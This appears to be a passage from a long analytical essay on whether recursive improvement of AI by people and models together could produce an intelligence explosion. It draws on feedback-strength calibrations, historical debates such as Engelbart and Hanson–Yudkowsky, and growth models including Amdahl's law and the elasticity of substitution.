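Multiplying the three numbers gives a feedback strength of about 0.56, below the required 1. But if outside inputs keep growing, efficiency would in the long run grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback, since 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. Joint improvement could therefore pass a modest test of speed without being able to sustain itself.

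### How far to trust the calibration

The weakest part of the calculation is how much research effort responds to capability, and Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence on this. Most studies compare people working with AI to people working without it, while the model depends on the effect of one additional point of capability.

The 9% comes from a rough comparison over time. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity were not conclusively above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive with AI. Growth of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four.

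The economists think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. But the effect may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the later points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. According to the paper, the effect should keep rising as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

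r is also uncertain. The paper bases it on efficiency tripling each year but lists several other estimates. The table shows the results of applying the same formula to four of them, with research effort still tripling each year and each point still adding 9%.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Extra effort needed per point | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
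| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The last row passes. The four estimates are not fully comparable, because the lower two cover only pretraining and the higher two cover the whole process of making a model. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for reaching a verdict, and the researchers at METR call the calibration "very loose".

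A laboratory could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. The paper calls such episodes growth spurts. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI keeps halving the computing power that process uses, the total falls from 100 to 75, 62.5 and 56.25, but never below 50, so efficiency can at most double. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, a web game based on these models, carries a similar warning that self-improvement may come in spurts.

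A shortage of computing power could have the same effect, because many algorithmic advances have paid off mainly at large scale. The paper considers an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or efficiency, whichever is lower. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further does nothing. The economists suggest that laboratories short of chips would look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, which might avoid this limit.

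An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving much less at other work. The feedback condition would hold and progress in algorithms would speed up, but it would be odd to call this an explosion of intelligence in general. So someone who judges by growth also has to decide which abilities must grow.

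### Naam's estimate and the replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks the feedback is much weaker. In his September 2026 guest essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That corresponds to a current feedback strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Under the rough calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

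Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would cause a runaway explosion, so he does not treat the absence of people as enough to make one. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the blog that published his essay, summarises his reasons. AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. Because returns diminish, each increase in capability should speed up research less than the one before, and further acceleration will take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that AI progress has sped up.

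The two estimates could differ partly because the engineers' fourfold productivity gain applies only to their own work, while research also takes computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6. The feedback strength then falls to 0.19, and the loop would need to be about five times stronger. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, it would need to be about eleven times stronger. Numbers like Naam's can therefore follow from the economists' model with less generous inputs, though this calculation is not his own.

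The most direct challenge has been to Naam's claim that progress has not sped up. METR researchers who examined Anthropic's internal data concluded that progress there did accelerate in late 2025. They guess that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the data are not public and use Anthropic's own index of capability. Even if the researchers are right, AI can account for most of an acceleration while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself without growing inputs. Their finding therefore counts more against Naam's view of recent progress than against his estimate of the feedback loop.

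The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went in a few years from making mistakes in simple addition to solving famous problems. If he is right, the feedback could strengthen quickly, and an estimate based on current data would soon be out of date. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which supports Naam on diminishing returns.

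*Quickly, There's No Time* reports that many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. The post treats superintelligence in 2027 as a realistic possibility but not as the baseline, and notes that small changes in acceleration can shift a forecast dramatically. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. His estimate reasonably describes how strong the loop is now if productivity gains are modest, but it is a weaker guide to how strong the loop will be after another two or three generations of models.

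### What measurements can show

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's study of explosion dynamics, comes close to making growth the only test of an intelligence explosion. His broad definition of recursive self-improvement allows people to take part, and he describes an intelligence explosion as rapidly escalating capability that this process may produce under certain conditions. A team of people and AI systems could therefore cause one. But Ord also gives two warnings about measurement that make growth harder to use as a test.

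As with chess ratings, the choice of scale can decide whether growth looks super-exponential. Suppose a model's score on a capability index starts at 100 and rises by 10 points in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third. The score grows by 10% a year, which is exponential. But Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the index, so each additional point multiplies it by about 2.7. On that scale, the same gains multiply capability by about 22,000 in the first year, 60,000 in the second and 180,000 in the third, which is super-exponential.

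Some measures reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. The table shows this for a system whose error rate falls by two percentage points a month.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Average tasks per mistake | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 | infinite |

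The lower row shows singular growth, but the system has only learned to do one set of tasks without errors. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

The strength of the feedback is a safer test of the growth's shape than the look of a graph. Stretching the capability scale makes capability respond more to efficiency but makes research effort respond less to capability, and the two changes cancel out. The estimate of 0.56 would therefore be the same on any such scale, although it still depends on which abilities the index covers.

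Ord also warns that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Two laboratories could have identical records and a feedback strength of 1.2 today. The strength might then stay there for years at one laboratory but drop to 0.5 after the next model at the other, because the easy improvements have run out. A laboratory at 0.56 might also rise above 1 later. Ord therefore treats a strength above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a strength below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how the strength has been changing and how much shorter the research cycle could become.

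The warning counts most against a definition that requires singular growth, because whether capability would ever reach infinity depends on the whole future course of the process. Past data can show whether AI progress accelerated between two dates. Cunningham and colleagues similarly write that even a local self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. Still, noisy data make it hard to tell a strength of 0.95 from one of 1.05, though the long-run results would be very different.

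### Growth that comes from spending

If growth decides what counts as an intelligence explosion, a company might seem able to buy one. Suppose its AI systems contribute nothing to research, but investors' money lets it multiply its training compute by three in one year, five the next and eight the year after. By the estimate in the economists' paper, its models would gain about 7, 10.5 and 13.5 points on the index. Progress would accelerate, and with enough money it could be very fast, but no gain in capability would have helped produce another.

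The objection works against a test that looks only at the growth curve, but not against a test for self-sustaining acceleration, which allows no growth in outside inputs. The company's progress would stop if the investors held its computing power constant. The test also allows no growth in staff. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew roughly two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so progress in those years can't show what a fixed group of researchers would achieve with better AI.

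But some spending is part of the feedback. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which train a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model and add its strength to that of the core loop. If the core loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic channels would have to contribute more than 0.44 for the whole to sustain itself. They expect these channels to be slower, and estimating them requires five more elasticities, including how much economic output rises with AI capability.

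Investment is harder to classify, since leading laboratories still fund much of their spending with outside money. That money is an outside input if investors would have provided it however good the latest model was. If they provided it because the model was better than expected, the investment is part of the loop, since the model's capability helped fund its successor. The same investment could be partly one and partly the other.

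Growth in chips, too, counts as part of the feedback if it happened because AI became more capable. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a software loop, in which AI writes better algorithms, from loops in which AI designs better chips or in which AI and robots build more of them. Holding the number of chips fixed is the right way to test the software loop. But if AI systems helped design or build the extra chips, excluding them would leave out some of the feedback.

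*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion based on the work each improvement takes. A system makes a "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work for another improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. Progress can accelerate in calendar time without this, for example when many more people work in parallel. Similarly, Garicano and Imas write that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has cost more than the last.

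This criterion agrees with the economists' condition if a comparable improvement means another doubling of efficiency and work means the effort of staff and chips. When the feedback strength is above 1, a fixed staff with fixed chips finishes each doubling with less work, and therefore sooner, than the last. At a strength of 0.56, each doubling takes more work than the last, and only a bigger budget can keep it from taking longer.

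Defenders of the growth view can therefore answer the objection about spending, but only by giving up a simple test. No leading laboratory has held its staff and chips constant to see whether progress continues to accelerate, and competition gives them little reason to try. Until one does, researchers have to infer self-sustaining acceleration from estimates of the feedback. They can count staff and chips relatively easily, but they are still mostly guessing how much a better model adds to research.

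## The view that any feedback between people and machines counts

Someone who counts any feedback as an intelligence explosion doesn't need those estimates. Gains in AI capability only have to help produce further gains, and they clearly do. People who hold this view add that the process is old, since humans have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years. They see joint improvement by people and their tools as normal, and a machine that improved itself alone would be the exception.

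### Improving people along with their tools

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, built a research programme on this idea in 1962 and called it "augmenting human intellect". In a passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes, Engelbart defined this as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and find solutions. He wanted a way of life rather than a set of isolated tricks, with hunches and trial and error working alongside powerful concepts, good notation and electronic aids.

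Engelbart set out to improve a system in which the person was only one part. He called it H-LAM/T, and *H-LAM/T*, a blog entry about it, explains that the letters stand for a human using language, artifacts and methodology, with training in all of them. Engelbart was part of such a system even before he had a computer, since he kept his notes on edge-notched index cards. With a word processor, the whole system can do more, although the person's brain is the same.

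Engelbart's team used the tools it built to build better ones, which he called bootstrapping. Engelbart and Ruilifson (1999) used the word in the title of a published talk about groups, *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*. Today, Weston and Foerster describe a similar aim, deliberate joint improvement, which they call co-improvement.

Engelbart wanted people to solve harder problems. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the same approach might lead to greater-than-human intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways this could happen: superhuman machines, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it "a much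 easier road" than pure AI because it starts from human minds that already work. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and regarding a well-networked group as a "combination organism". He wrote that the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge counts joint improvement as one route to the singularity, but he doesn't think that any feedback between people and machines is enough. He considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and says technical progress without it would bring only "a glut of technical riches". In 1993 he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test, yet he still expected the singularity to come between 2005 and 2030.

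### Chollet and Karpathy

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, used the long history of tools to argue against an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet argues that the ability to design AI resides mainly in "our external, collective tools" and only secondarily in brains. In his view, no single person could build an AI cleverer than a human, but billions of people with books, computers and mathematics might, over a very long time. He concludes that the self-improving system is civilisation, and that better artificial brains will join that loop without changing its character.

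On the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet calls science the closest thing to a self-improving superhuman AI that exists today. Science produces technology, and technology produces better instruments, which speed up science. Yet he sees no explosion, because whenever one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. As a result, he argues, science consumes exponentially more resources but makes roughly linear progress. His evidence is a study, co-written by Michael Nielsen, that asked experts to rate the significance of past discoveries. The ratings stayed flat over more than a century. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since experts may have no good way to express that one discovery mattered a thousand times more than another.

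Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, draws on much the same history. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades". He described language models as part of a series of tools, along with search engines, code editors and autocomplete, that help engineers build the next round of software. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in economic output figures and couldn't find them, because each spread slowly and its effects blended into the existing growth trend. He expects the same of AI, with growth staying at about 2% a year.

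Chollet and Karpathy agree on most of the facts. Both see feedback throughout society and expect AI to continue it at a fairly steady pace. But Chollet concludes that there is no intelligence explosion, while Karpathy concludes that everyone is living in one. Evidently, we can't settle which of them is using the term correctly by pointing to the feedback.

Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Karpathy, objected that the pace hasn't always been steady. By his figures, the economy grew by about 0.02% a year some 10,000 years ago and grows by 2% now, so its doubling time has fallen from roughly 3,500 years to 35. He thought a machine that supplies labour itself, as if billions of extra people had arrived, could cause another such jump in growth. Karpathy replied that computers had already taken over a great deal of human calculation without causing one, though he said he was open to persuasion.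 They disagree mostly about whether growth will jump again, rather than about how to define an intelligence explosion.

Patel has since become more confident. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects automated AI research to produce so much progress in one year that AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. According to *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, Karpathy has been trying to automate parts of AI research with agents. In one attempt, which he called autoresearch, an agent found 20 small changes to the way a language model trains, and the same changes cut a larger model's training time by about a tenth (Fortune, 2026). This could be another ordinary speed-up of the kind Karpathy described, unless it makes further changes easier to find.

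### The exchange over Engelbart

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this difference in November 2008 on the blog where both then wrote. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the posts in a book.

Hanson first imagined a company called UberTool, whose staff would improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and repeat this rapidly until they could more or less take over the world. He asked his readers what would convince them that such a plan was reasonable. The next day he wrote that Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart had understood early on that computer tools can improve one another unusually quickly, and he then led a skilled team that spent years building tools for its own use. In 1968 he showed about 1,000 computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing in one demonstration. Engelbart never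 said his team might take over the world. But Hanson thought that if reinvesting in tools could ever put a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team was the perfect case, and he asked what odds a sensible observer should have given it.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's programme was "insufficiently recursive". He compared it to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler applied to its own code might become 50% faster, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding further improvements. He thought the same of word processing. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% is really 2%. The rest of the labour is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which Yudkowsky said people do in the shower, using parts of the brain that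 Engelbart's tools did not improve. Inventing the next tools depended on those same parts.

Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart's team was too small compared with the world around it. In his illustration, a productivity gain of 50% leads to a further 10% and then to 1%, which makes the team about 67% more productive. That is too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. The team also cannot apply its tools to progress that others make. If it produces only 1% of the technical progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own work speeds up the whole by 0.5%. Yudkowsky granted that Engelbart had succeeded in one sense, since the mouse spread around the world, but it did so as part of ordinary economic growth.

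The argument about the brain was a good one in 2008. A computer mouse does very little to help anyone design a better mouse, but a language model that writes code helps build the next model, which then writes better code. In Anthropic's account of its own history, people wrote the code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit entire files. The researchers' brains have stayed the same, as Yudkowsky said they would. But AI now does some of the thinking, and that work helps improve the AI itself, with a new version every few months.

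His conclusion could still be right, because it depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each 50% gain had led to another of the same size, three rounds would have made Engelbart's team 3.4 times as productive, instead of 1.67 times. Feedback strength, the portion of each gain that comes back as further gains, determines where AI research falls between those cases. The estimates of it in the last section ranged from 0.1 to a little above 1.

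Yudkowsky's point about hidden labour still applies to such estimates. Engineers who feel four times as productive may be counting the work they can see, much as Engelbart noticed the typewriter. Writing code may never have been the main difficulty in finding a better training method. Autoresearch is similarly limited, because its agent was tuning a different, much smaller model, so its discoveries did not make the agent better at research. They would first have to be used to train the agent's successor.

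The argument about the outside world holds up less well today. A laboratory that makes its own models, coding agents and training methods produces far more than 1% of the progress it uses. If it produced half, a 50% gain would speed up the whole by 25%, fifty times Yudkowsky's figure. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an independent estimate by METR that benchmark scores at Anthropic rose in one year by as much as they would earlier have risen in two. This doubling falls short of a runaway acceleration, and AI may account for only part of it, but it is still much larger than any effect the computer mouse could be claimed to have had on the design of mice.

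### Whose intelligence?

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Good's definition concerns the machine, whose intelligence surpasses man's. Engelbart wanted to improve a team, and Chollet is concerned with society as a whole. A model, a team and a society can improve at different rates. If a laboratory's models improve quickly while its staff understand them less and less, the laboratory can achieve more every month without its staff becoming cleverer.

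Even a single model's abilities depend on people well outside the laboratory. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire experts to turn their jobs into exercises for AI agents. A specialist in buyouts, for example, designs a simulated office with documents, a spreadsheet and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy such exercises by the thousand. AI agents now help make them, partly by interviewing the experts, so the feedback passes through people who may never have met an AI researcher.

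Burtsev, whose model already counted researchers as part of the system, shows mathematically why the choice of system matters. His central quantity is a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of new infections each case of a disease causes. He calculates it by dividing the gain an improvement brings to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

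He then considers several connected laboratories. They read one another's papers, reuse software and hire one another's staff, so an improvement at one can raise productivity at another. In an invented example with two laboratories, each unit of improvement at one produces 0.6 units there in the next round and 0.5 units at the other.

| Round | One laboratory, no sharing | Laboratory A, sharing | Laboratory B, sharing | A and B together |
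|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.666 | 0.665 | 1.331 |

The improvement fades unless the laboratories share it, in which case the total grows by 10% a round, even though neither laboratory has a reproduction number above 1. In general, the network amplifies improvements when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transfers exceeds 1, and here that eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

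Burtsev simulated three such networks. In the open one, every developer is below 1 on its own, but they share a lot, and they go from AGI (here, broad competence across many tasks) to superintelligence in about 2.8 years. In the closed one, the leading laboratory is exactly at 1 and shares little, and the same step takes 6.1 years even though research effort is a quarter higher. The third network has the most research effort but slow and uneven sharing. It reaches AGI first, then takes about 4.4 years to reach superintelligence. Burtsev chose all these parameters for illustration, and nobody has measured how much real laboratories contribute to one another's progress, so the model proves that collective amplification is possible but not that it is happening.

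Still, the possibility complicates the test for self-sustaining acceleration, which doesn't allow outside inputs to grow. Laboratory B's discoveries are an outside input to laboratory A but feedback within the industry as a whole, so every laboratory could fail the test while the industry passed it. Much of the sharing would go through people, who publish papers and change jobs, so an explosion of this kind could depend on them even if AI did most of the research inside each laboratory. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence behind METR's estimate on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. If that is right, laboratories could benefit greatly from each other's discoveries, but they also have a reason to limit sharing.

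It is less clear that a network of competitors has an intelligence of its own. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says it matters little whether something is a hundred agents or one, provided that from outside it behaves coherently and pursues goals. But he doubts that people combine well. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. By Yudkowsky's criterion, a laboratory is a better candidate for a single intelligence than an industry is, and civilisation is a weak candidate. He does not restrict explosions to a single place, though, and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on the difference between local and distributed ones.

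Distinguishing what improves from what does the improving removes much of the difficulty. In AI research, the models improve, and a team or an industry of people and models improves them. Good is concerned with the intelligence of the machines, and that concern doesn't depend on machines alone doing the improving. Chollet and Karpathy can treat the improver and the thing improved as one because they are writing about civilisation, which improves itself.

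### A word for all of history

The main objection to the loosest test is that it would date the intelligence explosion to the first writing, or the first stone tools. The term would then cover all of technical history and wouldn't distinguish any period within it. Chollet's own examples of self-improving systems include robots that make better robots, military empires and personal investment. MIRI accepts that the world is full of such systems if the phrase means "any positive feedback loop whatsoever", and then mentions nuclear weapons, in which neutrons release more neutrons. That loop has the same form as compound interest, but it runs far faster than a person can react. The broad use also conflicts with Good's standard from 1962, since a process that covers all of technical history can't be far faster than everything that came before.

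People who hold the broad view can reply that all of this is one kind of process that varies in strength. The historical record partly supports them. As *From Grind to Grasp* notes, writing, printing and digital networks let people preserve knowledge, share it and work on it in parallel. Some of the acceleration in technical progress therefore came from the number of people at work, not only from better tools.

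Whether those extra people count as feedback again depends on the system. New colleagues are an outside input to a research team, but population growth was part of the loop for a whole society, because better farming fed more people, who had more ideas. If Kremer's finding about population is right, that loop accelerated over the last million years. Karpathy's claim that the explosion has been going on for a very long time is therefore strongest for the distant past and weakest for the last two or three centuries, where he finds steady 2% growth, which he expects to continue.

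Grading feedback by strength also takes weak feedback into account. In Burtsev's reference case, which has no feedback, superintelligence arrives after 96 years. In another of his scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, so the feedback never becomes self-amplifying, but superintelligence arrives after 74 years. These figures are illustrations too, but a difference of 22 years would matter to anyone making plans.

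However, this reply gives up the claim that any feedback counts. If the strength of the feedback decides what counts as an explosion, the broad view becomes a version of the growth view, applied to a larger system that includes people.

Including people in the feedback loop makes it harder to say how fast an explosion must be. The problem came up in the discussion of the 2008 posts, where one reader argued that human society was already exploding. Yudkowsky answered that it was, relative to the rest of the biosphere, and proposed keeping the word "foom", the debate's slang for an intelligence explosion, for things that go very fast relative to the observer. Another reader objected that anyone speeding up along with the process would then never reach the explosion. A third answered that humans wouldn't be speeding up with it, but some would if people and AI systems improved AI together. A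 researcher whose agents let her do twice as much each year might find the pace manageable, while a regulator who reads the results once a quarter sees an explosion in the same data.

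## Whether a remaining human share limits the growth

People who remain involved in improving AI might limit progress to their own pace. If they always did, joint improvement could never become an explosion, and a test based on growth would in practice give the same results as a test based on autonomy. Whether they do depends on how much of the work people still do, how well AI can make up for a shortage of people, and how long the human steps take.

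### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a machine speeds up only part of a program, because some steps have to run one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, applies the formula for this limit to people and AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the thinking that only people can do corresponds to the steps that have to run in sequence.

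If people must do a share h of the work in sequence, and AI makes everything else N times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/N)

Suppanose a project takes 100 days, 10 of which are human work. If AI does the other 90 days' work 20 times as fast, that part takes 4.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, so it goes 6.9 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the human work would still take 10 days, so the project would go 10 times as fast.

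| Human share of the original time | AI part 20 times as fast | AI part 1,000 times as fast | AI part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 91 | 100 |

For a laboratory in the middle row with AI that is 20 times as fast, cutting the human share to 1% helps more than making the AI infinitely fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether the human share can shrink. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law (2026)*, which is about computer hardware, lists a fixed split between the two kinds of work as one of the formula's assumptions.

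Removing people from AI research would not remove the work that has to be done in sequence. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that timed language model teams of different sizes on sets of subtasks that depended on one another to different degrees. Larger teams finished independent subtasks much faster but gained almost nothing on highly sequential ones, and Amdahl's law bounded the gains. A fully automated laboratory would face the same kind of limit wherever one experiment has to wait for the result of another.

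A laboratory can also use faster help to attempt more, instead of finishing the same project sooner. Gustafson's law is based on this idea, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions it as a counterpoint. Suppose people still work for 10 days of the 100-day project, and AI works for the other 90 at 20 times the old speed. The laboratory then gets through 10 + 90 × 20 = 1,810 days' worth of work, or 18.1 times as much. This holds only if the human work doesn't grow with the project. Running 20 times as many experiments on one question may not take more human thought, but asking 20 times as many good questions probably would.

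### A condition for accelerating growth

Amdahl's law says how much faster a given job gets when AI has a given speed. In AI research, the results of the job make the AI better at the next one, so a model of growth also needs an equation for progress. Most economists who study the question start from one that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a laboratory gets from a given set of chips, and R is research input. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects the next discovery. If φ is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by only about 41%, so the percentage growth rate falls unless research input rises. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of improvements by about 52%.

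Research input combines human labour L, which stays fixed, with AI labour. If the number of chips is fixed too, AI labour is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Let s be the weight of AI labour and 1 − s the weight of human labour. Leaving out constants:

R = L^(1−s) × A^s

A weight of 0.6 means that 1% more AI labour adds 0.6% to research input. If research consists of many equally important tasks, s is also the share of tasks that AI does. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

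dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λs)

This has the same form as the standard equation for the four shapes of growth, with φ + λs in place of p. Growth is therefore super-exponential when φ + λs is greater than 1, which means s must exceed (1 − φ)/λ. This threshold equals 1/r, because the returns to research, r, are λ/(1 − φ).

| Returns to research (r) | Weight that AI labour must exceed | Weight that can stay human |
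|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none is enough | none |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | just under 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | just under 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | just under 0.50 |

Under these assumptions, an intelligence explosion can happen while people still contribute to the work. If r is 2, people could permanently keep almost half of the weight, even if their number never grew. But growth would slow down if r were below 1, even with AI doing everything. The condition is equivalent to a feedback strength above 1, because that strength is r × s here.

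The human part still affects the pace. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, so r is 1.2, and efficiency starts out tripling every year. If AI does everything, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after about nine years. If AI has a weight of 0.9, it takes about 23 years. For much of that time the growth would be hard to tell from an ordinary exponential, because the growth rate doubles only after efficiency has doubled 25 times.

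Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which summarises their 2026 paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, AI systems take over some of the tasks in every sector, including research, and the extra output pays for more computing power to run and train more AI. Growth becomes explosive if AI takes over 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, long-run growth only doubles, so most of the increase comes between 8% and 13%.

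Their threshold is far below 0.83 because the loop is much larger. Output can be reinvested in chips and other capital, and returns have historically diminished much less in hardware research than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. In one illustrative calibration, which ignores bottlenecks, fully automated software research and a little automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

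On these figures, people could still do 87% of the work in an exploding economy, which would refute the idea that an explosion can happen only without them. But the result depends on how the model combines human and machine work.

### When AI cannot make up for missing people

In the formula for R, more AI labour can compensate without limit for a shortage of people. In an economy where AI does 13% of the tasks, the same kind of formula implies that a million times as much AI labour would multiply output by six, even if the other 87% were done no faster. If every task were strictly necessary, output could rise by at most about 15%, through moving people from the automated tasks to the rest.

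Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, a laboratory uses σ% more of it relative to human labour. If σ is zero, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The formula for R has an elasticity of exactly 1.

When the elasticity is below 1, human labour puts a ceiling on research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works this out for AI research that consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. The table uses the paper's formula for an elasticity of 0.5 and a laboratory where AI can do 90% of the tasks, with human labour and the research input of people working alone both set to 1.

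| AI labour | Research input | Gain in research input from 1% more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.89% |
| 100 | 55 | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.01% |

Research input approaches 100 but never reaches it. The last column shows the weight s, which is no longer constant. With r at 1.2, growth accelerates only while s is above 0.83, and s drops below that once there is about 16 times as much AI labour as human labour. With r at 2, growth accelerates until there is 81 times as much, when research input is about 50 times what the people supplied alone. The laboratory's growth speeds up for a time, possibly by a great deal, but the acceleration does not sustain itself.

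Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose 2017 paper began the economic literature on the subject, stress full automation. According to Tadepalli, they do so because of the Baumol effect, in which the parts of an economy that improve slowly come to dominate its costs and slow its overall growth. In an AI laboratory, as AI gets better at coding, a larger share of time and money goes to the work people still do.

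In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because strengthening the other links doesn't make a chain stronger. As Davidson and colleagues describe the result, each additional AI worker adds less value when there are already many of them, and the growth that AI causes trails off. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important and accept that their 13% figure leaves them out.

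A ceiling can still be very high. Tadepalli's formula for it is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if people must do 10% of tasks | Ceiling if people must do 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | about 370 | about 130,000 |

The top row is Amdahl's limit. The other rows are higher because a laboratory can partly make up for scarce human judgment by having AI do more of everything else. For example, if nobody has time to choose carefully among 50 ideas, the AI systems could test them all.

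An elasticity above 1 removes the ceiling. As AI labour becomes abundant, its weight climbs towards 1, so growth comes to depend very little on human labour, even if people keep working. The condition for accelerating growth then approaches r > 1, the condition for fully automated research. If the elasticity is 2 and the two kinds of labour start with equal amounts and equal weights, AI labour has a weight of 0.91 once it has grown 100-fold and 0.99 once it has grown 10,000-fold.

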